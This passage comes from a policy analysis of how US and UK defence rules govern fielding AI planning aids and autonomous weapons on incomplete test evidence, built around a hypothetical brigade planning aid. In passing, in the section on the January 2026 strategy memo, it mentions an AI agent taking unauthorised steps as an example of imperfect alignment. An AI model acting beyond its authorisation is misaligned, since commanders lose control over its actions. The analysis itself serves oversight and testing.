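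Nobody has good figures for the delay. Carroll searched public and internal government records and found no benchmark for the whole process or any stage of it. The best number in her study comes from a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, in which timelines reached 36 months. That is the longest time among one firm's clients, so it is a poor guide to how long a typical project takes. In the invented case, the supplier replaces its model every four months, so it would go through nine versions during a 36-month review.

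According to Carroll, the delays start when a programme has to find an official with the right authority and time to help, because no public directory of them exists. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, and each may be responsible for hundreds of systems. Officials often want different documents, and some keep their requirements on websites that the applicant can't open. More than half of the projects in the survey lost time waiting for logins or access.

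The officials' incentives also favour delay. The law holds them responsible for preventing breaches but, until recently, did not hold them responsible for the consequences of a late system. A former intelligence officer told Carroll that he believed civilians had died because software fixes were waiting for an ATO. This is one person's account and would be hard to prove, but delay can cause real harm that no security assessment records.

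Congress tried to change these incentives in section 1521 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026. The section requires deadlines, written reasons for delays, a way to appeal, and reports to Congress twice a year. Those reports could eventually provide the missing figures.

A review can be slow without being thorough. Carroll describes assessments that range from a telephone call to a physical inspection, and assessors who don't understand the software they are assessing. Some programmes go "authorizing official shopping" for someone who will ask for less. A programme that spends a year finding an undemanding official still gets little scrutiny.

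Carroll's study relies on documents and practitioners' accounts, its breakdown of time by stage is only illustrative, and the drone programme it follows through the process is hypothetical. This evidence supports her claim that the early stages cause much of the trouble for new suppliers, but it is not enough to estimate how much time a particular reform would save.

### Using another unit's authorization

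The hypothetical brigade has ten weeks. Its quickest route may be reciprocity, in which one authorizing official accepts an assessment that another has already approved. Evidence that a cloud service encrypts its data is as valid in the mountains as on lowland, so repeating the assessment would waste time.

Reciprocity often fails because officials want different controls and formats, can't easily search one another's files, and have little reason to rely on one another's judgement. Carroll therefore recommends letting a system spread across the services as soon as it has a valid ATO from any official and meets published critical controls. AI "red teams" would continuously run automated attacks to find new weaknesses, and a list of exceptions would exclude nuclear command systems and other high-risk platforms.

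This would be a sensible reform for security evidence. It would be riskier for general-purpose models if commanders took the wider authorization to mean that the model suited their mission, because evidence about advice transfers less easily than evidence about encryption. The automated attacks would not test that suitability unless someone also told the red team to look for bad plans. A brigade that borrowed another unit's ATO for the planning aid should also ask for that unit's operational test report and check whether the unit worked in mountains.

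Under one form of reciprocity in Instruction 8510.01, a receiving organisation cannot refuse to deploy a system if the Pentagon's central risk committee has accepted the system's security risk on behalf of the whole department. This prevents local officials from blocking a shared service over a formality. But a unit with doubts about the system's advice would have to raise them outside the authorization process.

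### The 2025 construct and the 2026 instruction

The Department of War announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct in September 2025, criticising the older framework for relying on static checklists and manual work. The construct has five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations) and replaces occasional "snapshot" assessments with automated monitoring. Its ten principles include reusing assessments and concentrating on the controls that matter most.

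The new approach seems to have replaced the old framework only in part, although the law firm Akin described it to clients as a replacement in *The Department of Defense Introduces Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* (2025). The online policy library of the Department of War still lists Instruction 8510.01, and Carroll maps the new phases onto the old steps. She thinks it is too early to judge the results. All ten principles concern cybersecurity or the speed of secure development, so the construct does not address whether a system gives accurate advice. Systems also reach initial operating capability during the build phase, before the "comprehensive validation" that precedes full operating capability.

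Under the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (Instruction 8430.01), which took effect on 8 September 2026, authorizing officials "will accept" standard machine-readable evidence from approved software platforms, such as security scans and lists of components, instead of repeating the assessment. The evidence must identify residual risks, including known weaknesses.

The second is a paragraph headed "Reliable AI". For each AI-enabled capability, the organisation responsible must identify the risks of its particular use, set measurable performance benchmarks, verify before deployment that the results are satisfactory, and keep monitoring them in service. This comes closer to closing the gap than anything else in either instruction, because a programme could no longer field the planning aid based on its security controls alone.

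The paragraph is better read broadly, as covering tools such as planning aids, because it refers to "each AI-enabled capability" and the instruction covers almost all Pentagon software. Its scope is still open to argument. It belongs to a section on AI in software development, most of which deals with tools that write code, so a programme manager might claim that it does not apply to a planning aid. The Pentagon could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that defines the scope.

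The organisation that wants to field the system also chooses the benchmarks and decides what counts as satisfactory. If the aid's ten night-movement errors were its only failures in the contractor's 400 problems, its overall score would be 97.5%, above a pass mark of 95%. A commander who saw only that score would not know that the error rate for night movement was 20%. The "Reliable AI" paragraph does not require the organisation to break down the results by condition, list what it did not test, or send the benchmarks to the authorizing official.

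Monitoring the aid in service would be harder than monitoring a website. Software can count failed logins immediately, but nobody knows that a timetable was wrong until a column arrives late, and even then the cause might have been a flat tyre. The brigade would have to compare planned and actual arrival times and send the results to the programme.

### AI-written compliance documents

Language models could reduce the delay, much of which comes from paperwork. Carroll recommends a central AI tool that would fill in forms, turn each official's requirements into a common format and help programme staff write contracts. Some intelligence agencies already generate documents automatically from the software that manages their systems. One practitioner told her that AI now searches a project's records to describe how the project meets each control.

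When a program reads a laptop's settings and records that encryption is on, the document is evidence about the laptop. If a language model instead writes this after reading a project's files, the document may be longer and better written, but it is evidence about the files, which may be out of date.

Authorizing officials rarely know every system in their queue well, and Carroll reports that they tend to take a complete, familiar-looking file as a sign of a careful programme. Such a file was never very good evidence of care, but it did at least show that somebody had done the work. If a model can produce a convincing file for any system, officials will need to look at the system itself. Carroll acknowledges that reviewers may trust automated output too readily, and argues that compliance staff should learn to audit it.

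Under Instruction 8430.01, AI-generated code is "unverified input" that a person must review, and the developers are responsible for the result. The Pentagon could apply the same rule to AI-written security plans. An assessor could choose 59 statements at random from a plan and check each against the running system. If all 59 were true, the assessor could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the plan's statements were false. A plan with 300 statements could still contain about a dozen errors, so the assessor should also check the most important controls individually.

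## When may a system be fielded before testing is complete?

US law and Pentagon rules let a unit receive a system before testing is complete if an official with the right authority agrees. The Pentagon created the routes for the most urgent needs during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, when troops needed jammers and armoured trucks faster than normal purchasing could supply them. Since January 2026, Hegseth has pressed the armed forces to field AI of every kind at a similar pace.

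### The lawful routes

Pentagon instructions from December 2019 govern urgent capability acquisition and the middle tier. A 2021 Army regulation covers "materiel releases", the Army's formal decisions to hand equipment to units. Title 10 of the US Code requires DOT&E's early-fielding report. The waiver in the last row comes from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

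| Route | Who decides | What they must write down | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent capability acquisition, for needs that a programme can meet within two years | The programme's decision authority, once the military has validated the need | The need, a plan for buying and testing, and the faults to accept for now | A review, normally within a year of entering service, of whether to drop the system, keep it for the current conflict or make it permanent |
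| Middle tier of acquisition, for prototypes and proven technology | The senior purchasing official of the military department, or a delegate | A decision memo, a purchasing strategy and a test strategy | Completion within five years, then a move to another route or to long-term support |
| Army conditional materiel release | The Army's release authority for that equipment | The requirements the system has not met, limits on its use, and a dated plan for meeting them | Full release once the system meets them |
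| Army urgent materiel release, for a stated operational need | The same authority, at the receiving command's request | The need, the known hazards and limits, and the command's acceptance of them | Another release decision before wider issue |
| DOT&E early-fielding report, for programmes under its oversight | Other officials decide to field; DOT&E must then report | Whether testing so far was adequate and what it showed | DOT&E's usual report before full-rate production |
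| Directive 3000.09 waiver for "urgent military need" | The Deputy Secretary of Defense, if one of four senior officials asks | The directive sets no form; Congress must receive the reasons | The directive's testing duties still apply |

In February 2026, GAO counted about 110 middle-tier efforts, most of them outside DOT&E's oversight. Only Congress can abolish the early-fielding report. The Pentagon and the Army can replace their own instructions and regulations at any time, so a programme office should check the current editions before relying on them.

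The invented brigade leaves in ten weeks, so an urgent materiel release would suit it best. The brigade's parent command would state the need, and the Army would list the planning aid's known problems, including its night-movement errors and the lack of mountain testing. The command would then accept those limits in writing. One advantage is that the people accepting the limits would be much closer to the aid's users than in the acceptance of mishap risk, where a representative may speak for dozens of units. The command would still not be told about reports that arrive out of order.

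All of these routes assume that somebody decides to issue equipment. But an officer can log in to an approved website and ask a commercial language model to plan a road march on the first day of using it. There may be no fielding decision for that use, and nobody to record what had not been tested.

### Which language-model uses Directive 3000.09 covers

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can act without a person's direct control. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find and rank potential targets and time the shot.

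Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive systems under human supervision do not need this review. The directive does not cover cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms or anything that is not a weapon system.

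The next table applies these rules to possible uses of a language model.

| Use | Does the directive apply? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting plans for a brigade staff, as the invented aid does | No | No |
| Suggesting targets to an analyst through a separate program | Probably not | No |
| Ranking targets inside a missile battery's own software, where an officer picks each one | Yes, as part of a semi-autonomous weapon | No |
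| Choosing and attacking targets from a drone with no further human decision | Yes, as part of an autonomous weapon | Yes, twice |
| Attacking an enemy's computer network | No | No |

An officer may get identical advice in the second and third uses. If the ranked list appears on the launcher's own screen, the directive requires rigorous and realistic testing, whichever purchasing route the programme used. If it appears on a laptop beside the launcher, the directive probably requires nothing. The officer's decision is equally hard and an error in the list equally dangerous in both cases.

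*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues for closing this gap by treating the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours updating the existing definitions. A definition that covered every planning tool would send hundreds of programs to three officials who could not examine them properly. The Pentagon could instead apply the directive's testing rules to software that gives targeting advice and reserve senior review for weapons that choose their own targets.

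The boundary will matter more if the Pentagon carries out its plans. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage AI starting actions while people monitor them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But a person who only monitors has not selected the target, so a weapon that worked this way would probably count as autonomous and need the full review.

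The waiver covers only the senior review. The service must still meet the directive's separate testing requirement, without senior officials checking whether the testing was good enough. This is reasonable in a real emergency, but without the review a programme office has less reason to test thoroughly.

The directive also defines "fielding" narrowly, as making a weapon available for operational use. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count, so a unit could try an autonomous weapon in an experiment before the second review. That makes sense if the experiment is meant to produce evidence for the reviewers, but the exclusion becomes a loophole if the unit keeps the weapon and the experiment has no end date.

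The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year. No new text appears to have become public, so the rules described here are those of the 2023 edition.

A week after Trump signed, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding, compresses testing or restricts human judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, that allies might respond by withdrawing access to bases, and that an enemy could provoke such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous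 weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, so outsiders cannot tell how much the reviews accomplish now or how much would be lost under a weaker rule.

### The January 2026 strategy memorandum

The directive leaves most language-model tools to general policy, and Hegseth changed that policy on 9 January 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memorandum to senior leaders and commanders, set up seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil and Agent Network, and listed Hegseth's expectations for all AI work.

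Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth told the Pentagon to treat the danger of moving too slowly as greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research usually refers to whether a system pursues the goals that its developers or users intend. Read that way, the sentence covers, for example, an agent that takes unauthorised steps, but not the invented aid's use of an outdated location, which is an ordinary error. A programme manager in a hurry could easily take it to cover both.

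Hegseth gave no evidence for the comparison and made no exceptions to it. An officer who thinks two more weeks of testing would be worthwhile for a particular system must therefore argue against a general rule.

The paragraph on obstacles is harder to interpret. It calls for eliminating "blockers to" a list of things that includes data sharing, authorizations to operate, and test and evaluation. This could mean removing whatever slows testing down, such as a shortage of testers or a queue for a test range. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that testing is itself one of the obstacles. The first reading would lead the Pentagon to hire testers, but the cuts to DOT&E eight months earlier suggest the second reading.

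Hegseth also told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive non-statutory requirements. The board cannot waive requirements Congress has written into law, but many of the safeguards for partly tested AI come from the Pentagon's own documents, as the next table shows.

| Safeguard | Where it comes from | Could the board waive it? |
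|---|---|---|
| Operational testing of a major programme before full-rate production | Statute | No |
| DOT&E's early-fielding report | Statute | No |
| Listing test limitations in the plan and the report | Pentagon instruction | Apparently |
| Users' concurrence before anyone accepts a Serious or High mishap risk | Pentagon instruction and standard | Apparently |
| Independent test data for AI, where the AI manual applies | Pentagon manual | Apparently |
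| Performance benchmarks for each AI capability | Pentagon instruction | Apparently |

The memorandum appears to let the board waive rules, but Pentagon lawyers may read that power more narrowly, and other officials may hold the only authority to waive a particular rule. The memorandum does not require the board to publish its waivers, give reasons for them or tell the unit that will use the system. Waiving the duty to list test limitations would be an especially bad choice. A tester can write the list in a few hours, so dropping it would save almost no time, and the official who signs for the system would no longer know what was missing.

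### New models within 30 days

Hegseth also ordered the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". There are good reasons for this, since newer models often make fewer mistakes and an old one may lose its supplier's support. The target only requires suppliers to make quick deployment possible, so a commander could still choose to wait.

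Thirty days is enough for some testing of the invented aid. Suppose a former staff officer needs 20 minutes to grade a draft. Four officers could grade a new model's drafts for the contractor's 400 problems in about four working days. Grading five drafts per problem, to measure how much the drafts vary, would take them 21 working days and use up the month. The independent agency's two-week exercise would not also fit, because a brigade cannot be spared every time a supplier releases a model.

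These reruns would catch a large drop in quality but might miss a modest one. The first model made errors in ten of the 50 night problems. A new model with a true error rate of 30% would make ten errors or fewer about one time in 13, and the programme would then conclude that nothing had got worse.

The deadline causes more trouble for an autonomous weapon. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms change so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. Replacing the language model that chooses its targets could well be such a change. Programme managers who followed both policies might have to send the same weapon back to the same officials several times a year, or convince themselves that each new model is similar enough to the last not to need a review.

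Hegseth's measures of success encourage speed too. The office reports every month on how quickly the projects deploy. It must also measure each AI system's usage and effect on missions, which will mainly determine later funding. Usage is a poor guide to accuracy because officers may keep using an aid whose errors they haven't noticed. The effect on missions could be a much better measure, depending on how the office defines it. Exercises that make little use of AI face a budget review, so testers should at least get more chances to watch these systems at work.

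### Agent Network

Agent Network is the pace-setting project closest to the invented aid. The January memorandum describes it as AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Each project had to be demonstrated to users for the first time within six months, so Agent Network's deadline was 9 July. The Pentagon announced on 25 June that it would field the tools.

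Cameron Stanley, the Chief Digital and AI Officer, said that the agents would give commanders better information faster and keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing but did not say who would do it, how much evidence would be enough, or whether commanders would see the results.

Existing rules supply few of these details. The operational testers' manual for AI excludes generative AI, and Directive 3000.09 probably does not cover the planning agents, though it would cover an agent built into a weapon. If Agent Network is on DOT&E's oversight list, DOT&E must approve the test plan, which would give the promise some force. Otherwise the office running the project can decide for itself what counts as rigorous.

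Testers could check Stanley's assurance about human judgement by planting errors in the agents' options, as they could for the invented aid. A commander given three options can catch a bad one only if the screen shows enough information to reveal the flaw.

### The argument for speed

The case for fielding early is stronger than Hegseth's one-sentence comparison suggests. During testing, units keep using the older method, which also fails. Staff officers who plan by hand make mistakes when they are exhausted, and nobody requires a test report on their planning. Tests are useful only if the results might change a decision. Early use also samples the conditions the unit actually meets, which test ranges can't do.

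Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, believes the Pentagon has historically deployed too little AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026). In his June memorandum, Trump wrote that competitors are fielding military AI with little regard for human oversight. An army that insists on complete evidence may therefore face an opponent with working tools while having none of its own.

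A simple calculation shows when this argument succeeds. Suppose an aid is either good or bad, and a good one prevents as much harm each month as a bad one causes. Let q be the chance that it is bad, t the number of months a reliable test would take, and d the number of months a bad aid would stay in use before anyone noticed and withdrew it. Testing first costs t months of benefit if the aid is good and avoids d months of harm if it is bad. It is the better choice when:

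q > t / (t + d)

| Length of the test | Time a bad aid would stay in use | Test first if the chance of a bad aid is above |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | One month | 67% |
| Two months | Twelve months | 14% |
| One week | One month | 20% |
| One week | Twelve months | 2% |

The first row supports Hegseth. If a unit will quickly notice that a tool is bad, it should usually take the tool now and find out. This is why early fielding works well for a drone that either flies or doesn't. The last row supports the testers, because a week of testing is worth doing even when everyone is fairly sure that the tool is good. Hegseth's general claim that delay is riskier can't be right in both cases. The calculation is crude, since real tests miss faults and harms are rarely equal.

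The case for speed depends heavily on noticing faults in service, and the evidence on that is not encouraging. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story, describes a GAO report of 14 October for which auditors surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using their system in operations, which is a good sign because it means they had looked. Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. But the Pentagon's Responsible AI division, which helps train staff in these practices, had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

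Planning errors are hard to tell from ordinary delays, so the hypothetical aid could keep using outdated locations for months. The brigade's case is therefore probably closer to the second and fourth rows of the table than to the first and third.

The size of the first deployment matters too. If the Pentagon gives the same aid to every brigade in the same month, they all share its faults, and none is left using the old method for comparison. Fielding the aid to one brigade first and recording what happens would limit the harm to that brigade and could still give the Army most of the benefit of speed, which would weaken the case for waiting.

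### Interim approval for counter-drone systems

Hegseth took a more careful approach in a memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons, which are needed urgently because cheap drones are already attacking troops. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft systems) summarises the memo. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. If testing points to a low or manageable risk, officials will grant interim or time-limited approval while the programme finishes the longer paperwork. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change has created a new risk.

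These rules are sensible and could work for language models. Approval depends on test results, and a time limit forces someone to look again. The rule on material changes would need to make clear whether a new version of a model counts as one. However, an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation, while the reported principles don't require one from an official who approves, which gives officials who dislike paperwork a reason to approve. Details may also have changed, because *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a new version on 10 November of what appears to be the same memo.

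Project Agincourt, which Hegseth created on 30 September to speed up the purchase of autonomous systems, relies more on experience in the field. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a 19 October letter in which the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts. They promised that nobody would declare a system ready "on paper", but did not say when operational testing would begin.

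Combat is the most realistic test of a system, but it is a poor experiment because conditions are uncontrolled, the crews who saw the worst failures may not survive to report them, and a month of good luck makes a system look better than it is. Combat results would be most useful as an addition to earlier tests under known conditions.

### What Congress requires

Congress has written some limits into law, and the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive them. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the AI provisions in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 include a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models, "sandboxes" (isolated computing environments for trying AI out) and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons.

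The assessment framework matters most for tools like the planning aid. The act requires a team under the Chief Digital and AI Officer to produce it by June 2027. A common method would let officials compare models and would stop each programme from setting its own pass mark. Until the framework is ready, units will receive several generations of commercial models under the 30-day target. The officer in charge of the framework also runs the office that must meet that target, so the assessment could become a formality that every model passes. Congress could prevent this by requiring the team to publish the names of models that fail, or at least send them to the defence committees.

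The act's provision on autonomous weapons is more specific. It requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09, according to a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University. The notice must explain the reasons for the waiver, describe the system and state how long the waiver should last, and it may include a classified annex. This creates a written record that the directive itself does not require. However, Congress is notified only after the decision, and only about waivers. A programme that classifies its weapon as semi-autonomous needs no waiver, so Congress will not learn of it through these notices.

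Section 1535 of the act also creates a steering committee to prepare the Pentagon for more advanced AI. The Deputy Secretary, who grants the waivers, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who takes part in the senior reviews, will lead it.

The fiscal 2027 act is still under negotiation. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, section 917 of the Senate committee's bill would authorise a new command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and authority to run operational tests. The House bill has no equivalent. Giving the command its own testers could be useful, because they would understand the technology and the command would not have to wait for another service's test agency. But the command would want its systems to succeed. Congress could at least keep those testers separate from the people who buy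 the equipment, as the services do with their own test agencies.

Trump's June memorandum removed limits that the Biden administration had set in October 2024, when it issued National Security Memorandum 25 and a framework for AI in national security. EPIC, a privacy group that opposes the change, notes in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the framework prohibited certain uses outright and required agencies to test "high-impact" AI in realistic conditions. An agency's chief AI officer could waive the testing requirement for a particular system, but only by explaining why in a written determination.

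Trump's memorandum rescinds the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework, though it is not named. The replacement is a governance policy for AI in national security systems, which was due by 3 September. Trump asked for this policy to follow, "to the extent appropriate", the rules for civilian agencies, which include testing before deployment and written waivers. He also ordered standard testing methods, due for White House review by 3 October and to be published only "where appropriate".

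The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that all the AI they adopt is designed to be robust, which it defines as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The brigade could establish that the planning aid is robust in the mountains only by testing it there or on mountain maps, but neither the memorandum nor the January strategy requires anyone to do so before the brigade leaves.

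## How do the United Kingdom and other states decide on limited evidence?

In the United Kingdom, a commander who runs a dangerous military activity such as flying is its "duty holder" and is personally accountable for the risk to life. In the United States, officials in the purchasing chain accept the risk of a mishap. British military aviation also has formal labels for aircraft and equipment that enter service on limited evidence, and the Ministry of Defence has had a separate policy for AI since 2024. International law requires many states, including the United Kingdom, to review the legality of each new weapon.

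### Duty holders

Military aviation has duty holders at three levels. The senior duty holder is normally the head of the service. An operating duty holder usually commands a large group of units, and a delivery duty holder commands the station or force that does the flying. Duty holders must keep the risk to life tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". Under British law, a safeguard counts as reasonably practicable unless its cost, time and trouble would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes.

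The system followed a 2006 fire that killed all 14 people aboard a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report on the official inquiry he led, found that the safety case, the documented argument that the aircraft was safe to fly, was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. The people who compiled it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

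In the example of the hypothetical planning aid, the British test would require a duty holder to explain why nobody had written a program to check the night timetables, because such a program would make a fatal crash far less likely than manual recalculation alone. A US programme should also reduce a risk before asking an official to accept it, but no individual commander has to personally justify the result.

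Personal responsibility gives the decision to someone who can stop the activity, but it does not produce evidence. A duty holder who has no data on mountain roads cannot show that the risk there is as low as reasonably practicable, and may refuse anything unfamiliar or trust the engineers' assurances. The duty also mainly concerns accidents, so it largely does not cover a poor plan that loses a battle.

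### Clearances for aircraft with thin evidence

Most British military aircraft fly under a Release To Service, which sets out each type's approved configurations and operating limits. The engineer responsible for the type's airworthiness recommends what the release should allow. The Release To Service Authority, an official acting for the senior duty holder, then authorizes the release. For a new aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator, also audits the recommendation.

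The rules are in Regulatory Article 1300. Its ninth issue came out on 28 November 2025, according to the Military Aviation Authority's web page *Regulatory Article (RA) 1300* (2014). The Authority classed the changes as minor in its *Notice of Authorized Amendment* (2025). The details below come from the consultation draft of the ninth issue, in the Authority's *Release To Service and Equipment Not Basic to the Air System* (2025), and match the eighth issue in substance.

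The article provides two special clearances. Both refer to the "Design Safety Target", the level of safety that the aircraft's design has to achieve.

| | Clearance with Limited Evidence | Operational Emergency Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The safety assessment is not fully substantiated, but the available evidence suggests that the aircraft will stay within its target | The intended use is likely to bring a higher risk to life than the target allows |
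| Permitted use | Flying within the limits in the release | Enemy action or another life-threatening emergency, training for these, or evaluating options for contingency plans |
| Who signs | The Release To Service Authority; for a whole aircraft, the Secretary of State for Defence | The Release To Service Authority, after which the operating duty holder must enable it for a particular activity and period |
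| Review | At least every 12 months | At least every 12 months |
| Maximum life | Five years, unless the programme goes through a further procedure with the regulator | No overall limit |

The authority can delegate these signatures to an officer of colonel's rank or equivalent, and the letter of delegation must cover both clearances, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Regulatory Article 1021*. The duty holders still own the remaining risk.

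The two clearances nearly separate residual uncertainty from residual risk. A Clearance with Limited Evidence means that the aircraft is probably safe enough but nobody has finished proving it. An Operational Emergency Clearance means that the danger is probably greater than normal and a commander has a reason to accept it. Under the US safety standard, both situations can be rated "High". The British distinction is imperfect because an official may also rely on limited evidence when judging that a use needs an Operational Emergency Clearance.

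Neither label suits a system whose risk nobody can estimate. An official cannot sign a Clearance with Limited Evidence without some basis for thinking that the aircraft will stay within its target. The definition of "Prohibited" covers this case, because it allows the authority to ban a use when the risk is too high or when too little is known to judge how likely a severe hazard is.

Part F of the release is a register of both kinds of clearance. Each entry lists the clearance's title, the aircraft or units it applies to, how it will end, its next review date and where to find the details. The details appear among the ordinary limits, with a reference to the register, so crews see the warning when they look up the limit. Emergency clearances have their own sub-section, which must indicate why the risk is high.

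A pilot can see that a clearance rests on limited evidence but may not learn whether the gap concerns icing, heavy loads or software, because the register does not record what evidence is missing. For emergency clearances, the engineers keep the full explanation of the risk in their own records. Adding a column to the register for the missing evidence would give pilots this information.

Two other labels would suit AI tools well. "Switch-on only" means that a crew may run the equipment but must not rely on it at all. "Not to be relied upon" can be narrower. The regulation's example is a moving map that crews may not use as their only source of position. The planning aid could similarly be labelled "Not to be relied upon for timetables on mountain roads."

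The crew must also be able to observe any limits from their instruments or by following a procedure. A staff officer can tell whether the brigade is in the mountains, so a ban on using the aid there would meet this requirement. A limit that applied only when reports arrived out of order would not, unless the screen showed the time of each report.

Regulatory Article 1300 does not cover army planning software, so it can only serve as a model for the planning aid. The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA regulatory notices (RN)* lists a 2025 notice on AI in aircraft systems that need design assurance, but such notices are administrative and impose no regulatory requirements.

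### Joint Service Publication 936

The United Kingdom's main policy on military AI is Joint Service Publication 936, Part 1 of which is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Unlike the US manual for operational testers, it covers language models. Its examples of covered systems include software that develops courses of action, so the invented aid would clearly be in scope. It excludes common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot when their output is low-risk. As in the United States, this leaves a gap if an officer asks an office assistant to plan a road march.

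Every use of AI in scope needs an ethical risk rating, which combines impact and likelihood. Despite the name, the assessment also covers reliability, safety and harm to people. The rating determines who approves the project:

- **Minor or Moderate:** the major organisation that runs the project, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision
- **Major:** a committee for the whole of defence, such as the one that approves investments
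- **Critical, and apparently Severe:** the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or ministers in exceptional cases

A cheap project can reach ministers if its ethical risk is high enough. AI used in weapons or in novel or contentious ways gets special attention, and project teams must refer it to the ministry's AI policy unit when the risk warrants a decision at the highest level.

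The approval level depends on the residual risk, which the policy defines as the risk when safeguards "are in place and working as intended". That assumption is generous here, because nobody has measured how often tired officers skip recalculating the night timetables. If they recalculated every one without a mistake, the aid's known night errors would do no harm, and the project might be rated Minor and approved locally. A project team should have to test a safeguard before using it to lower the rating.

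Under UK Ministry of Defence policy, when there is considerable uncertainty, for example because the operating environment is changing quickly, the people who own the resulting risk must understand it and communicate it to everyone involved in operating the system. Project teams must demonstrate how an AI system behaves across its intended operating conditions, including realistic edge cases, and show that it behaves safely outside them. The ministry also recognises an "assurance risk", meaning that the process of checking an AI system may itself be unreliable because the system's requirements are vague or its behaviour is unpredictable. If this risk is too great, the project must not use AI.

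Each major organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure its AI projects have proper assurance. All have now done so, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Each organisation's executive board must send the Second Permanent Under Secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence. When a system moves to another organisation, for example from developers to an operational command, the receiving officer "must understand and accept the risk of using the product".

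Senior AI officers are closer to auditors than to duty holders. They oversee a whole portfolio, from personnel software to weapons, while a duty holder is accountable for the lives an activity puts at risk. Unless the two compare their files, a project could satisfy the AI officer and still leave the duty holder with a risk nobody had explained.

It is unclear how far projects follow the policy. Its cover note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many supporting tools were still in development. Projects that cannot meet a requirement may tailor it if they assess and manage the extra risk. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) describe the senior officers as "in the foothills" and guidance on evidence as still to come. Part 2, which contains the risk assessment toolkit, was not publicly available in mid-2025, according to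 *Supporting Resources*, a page from a training tool that the ministry's research laboratory helped create. The ministry promised to review the policy at least every two years, so a review of the November 2024 edition is due by next month.

### Legal reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". They must do this when they study, develop, buy or adopt it. The United Kingdom has joined the protocol. Although the United States has not, it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

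The reviewer, usually a military lawyer, first checks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one does for nerve gas. The reviewer then applies general rules to decide whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, whether a user can direct it at a military target and limit its effects as the law requires, and whether it would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. These judgements concern the weapon's normal or expected use, and the reviewer does not have to foresee every possible misuse.

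*A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2006, advises reviewers to consider technical evidence such as the accuracy and failure rate of the targeting mechanism, and to repeat the review if a state modifies the weapon. Legal reviewers therefore need the list of test limitations as much as engineers do.

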